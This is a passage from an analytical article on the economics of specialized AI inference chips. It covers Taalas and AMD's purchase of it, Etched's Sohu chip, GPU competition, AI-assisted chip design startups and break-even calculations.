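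Taalas built its first product with 24 people and $30 million. Its engineers did much of the layout by hand, which The Next Platform's interview with Bajic describes as "a throwback to the 1970s". So a small team could build a highly specialized chip even before AI agents made labor cheap. The main uncertainty for Taalas is whether customers will commit to one model for long enough.

AMD thinks the approach has value. It completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion that depends on future conditions (박, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, 2026). *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (Futurum, 2026) suggests that AMD also wanted the two-month design cycle, just as AI agents make it much cheaper to start a chip. AMD plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs but hasn't announced any products or dates (*AMD купила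 разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, 2026).

### Etched and a chip for one kind of model

Etched started in 2022 with a less extreme bet. Its Sohu chip was meant for transformers, the type of model behind nearly all large language models. Etched originally said that Sohu couldn't run most recommendation models or older image models.

Etched seems to have broadened its plan. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in the company, says the idea expanded from transformers to inference in general. The research firm Sacra says Etched has tested models including Mamba, which is not a transformer. But Infobae's *Etched evalúa ofertas que la valúan hasta en 50.000 millones de dólares* (2026) still described Sohu as a transformer-only chip in October. If Sacra is right, Etched gave up some specialization to reach more customers.

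In June 2026 Etched (2026) announced a working chip, $800 million in funding and more than $1 billion in signed contracts. eWEEK's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) noted that the company had named no customers and published no independent benchmarks at that point. The trading firm Jane Street has since received one of the first systems, but it also led a $700 million investment in Etched, so it is not a neutral judge.

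That investment valued Etched at $21 billion (Deutscher 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*), and by October investors were reportedly discussing a valuation of $40–50 billion. These valuations reflect the sales investors expect. Etched's announced contracts equal less than 1% of NVIDIA's revenue in a single recent quarter.

A hardware company also needs much more than chip design. Etched, for example, has opened a factory in Taiwan and built a data center, a test facility and a prototyping laboratory in San Jose (Etched's *Frontier inference clusters* (2026)). It would still have to pay for all of these if design labor were cheap.

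### Why programmable chips may keep their share

Cheap labor also helps NVIDIA's customers, because AI can write software that runs faster on GPUs. Suppose the $2,000 saving in the example comes from a specialized chip doing a job for $4,000 that costs $6,000 on a GPU. If better software makes the GPU 20% faster, its cost falls to $5,000 and the saving to $1,000. The break-even number with cheap design labor then doubles from 46,000 to 92,000, close to its level before design labor became cheap. Better software could improve the specialized chip too, but GPUs have more users, so programmers have more reason to improve GPU software.

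Changes in AI models can have a similar effect. If a chip would save $2,000 over 36 months of use but the AI model it was built for falls out of use after 12, it saves only $667. The company would then need 138,000 copies, even if labor were 90% cheaper. The Next Platform argues that major model releases are getting further apart and that users grow attached to old models, which would help companies like Taalas.

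Large buyers also prefer hardware they can move between jobs. Suppose two services each need 40,000 to 60,000 chips, depending on the hour, but always need 100,000 in total. A company that runs both on one kind of chip needs 100,000. If it uses a different chip for each service, it needs 60,000 of each, or 120,000 in all. The specialized chips must then cost at least 17% less for the same work before the company saves money.

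Suppliers' minimum orders set another limit. If a packaging company won't accept an order for fewer than 75,000 units, a chip that would break even at 46,000 units still needs demand for 75,000. During a shortage, suppliers have even less reason to take small orders.

### Projects, tapeouts and chips in use

Announcements of new chips can mislead readers about how many are in use. MatX, a startup that plans a chip for both training and inference, had not taped out when Sacra's *Etched Production Lead Over MatX* compared it with Etched. The next table shows how far several projects have come.

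| Chip | Furthest stage reported | Evidence of use in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Architect Labs' Redwood | Running on an FPGA, no tapeout | None |
| MatX's first chip | In design, no tapeout | None |
| Taalas's HC1 | Working chips behind a public demonstration | None |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Working chips, with deployment planned | None |
| Etched's Sohu | First systems with customers | Over $1 billion of contracts |
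| Google's TPU | Several generations in production | In Google's data centers since 2015 |

Counts of AI-assisted designs don't show whether cheaper design produces more specialized chips either. Tom's Hardware reports that Cadence and Synopsys both announced hundreds of designs completed with their AI tools in 2023–2024, but customers would have built many of those chips anyway. The growth in custom chips also began before AI agents could design anything. In 2022 SemiAnalysis wrote that nearly every major company had a chip strategy and that there were more chip startups than ever. A rise in tapeouts for small markets, followed by repeat orders, would be better evidence of an effect from AI.

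Large cloud companies already have a strong reason to design their own chips. In the earlier supply example, an accelerator costs $15,000 to make and sells for $40,000. A cloud company whose own chip did the same work would save up to $25,000 per chip, so it could recover even IBS's $725 million design cost after as few as 29,000 chips. This helps explain why several cloud companies were reportedly preparing to use TSMC's 2-nanometer process by 2027 despite the cost (TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025)).

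Cheap labor is more likely to affect how many kinds of chip these companies build. Suppose one of them considers an extra version of a chip for 100,000 of its machines. At an NRE of $200 million, the version must save $2,000 per copy to break even, but at $92 million it needs to save only $920. Reusing parts of an existing chip, as Meta does with its related MTIA designs, would lower the required saving further.

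### AI-first design companies

Startups such as Ricursive and Cognichip hope to sell cheap chip design to others. Ricursive, founded by two of the researchers behind Google's AI layout method, had reportedly raised about $335 million by February 2026. Like Etched's valuation, that sum reflects investors' hopes. Cognichip's published result covers only design steps before layout.

The price these companies charge will determine how many more chips become worthwhile. In the example, making labor 90% cheaper saves $108 million. If an AI design company kept half of that as its fee, the customer's NRE would be $146 million and it would break even at 73,000 copies instead of 46,000. Competition between design companies would push the fee down, as would customers' ability to run general-purpose AI agents themselves.

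These startups could succeed without increasing the variety of chips. Existing chipmakers have the most design work to hand over, and they might use their help to finish the same products sooner or with fewer engineers.

### More experiments with the same wafers

Testing a new chip takes few wafers. Ten extra projects a year with 25 wafers each would use 250 wafers, or 0.2% of the 120,000 that the company in the earlier supply example receives. Leading-edge masks for those ten projects would cost $300 million or more, so money would limit the number of experiments long before factory capacity did.

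Trying more designs helps because companies can keep the best one. If the performance of competing designs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10%, the best of four would be about 10% better than average, and the best of 16 about 18% better. Trying four times as many designs would therefore improve the best one by about 7%. Unusual designs could bring larger gains because their results vary more. With a standard deviation of 20%, the best of 16 would be about 35% better than average.

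But if a winning chip that does 18% more work per wafer gets only a tenth of the wafers, total computing output rises by just 1.8%. Much of the benefit of variety can therefore be lost when software ties customers to an older chip.

A few specialized designs could add to the supply of chips by using factories that other accelerators don't need. HC1 uses TSMC's older N6 process and needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. But it holds only 8 billion weights on an 815-square-millimeter die, so a copy of DeepSeek-R1 would take 84 chips, more than one wafer can provide.
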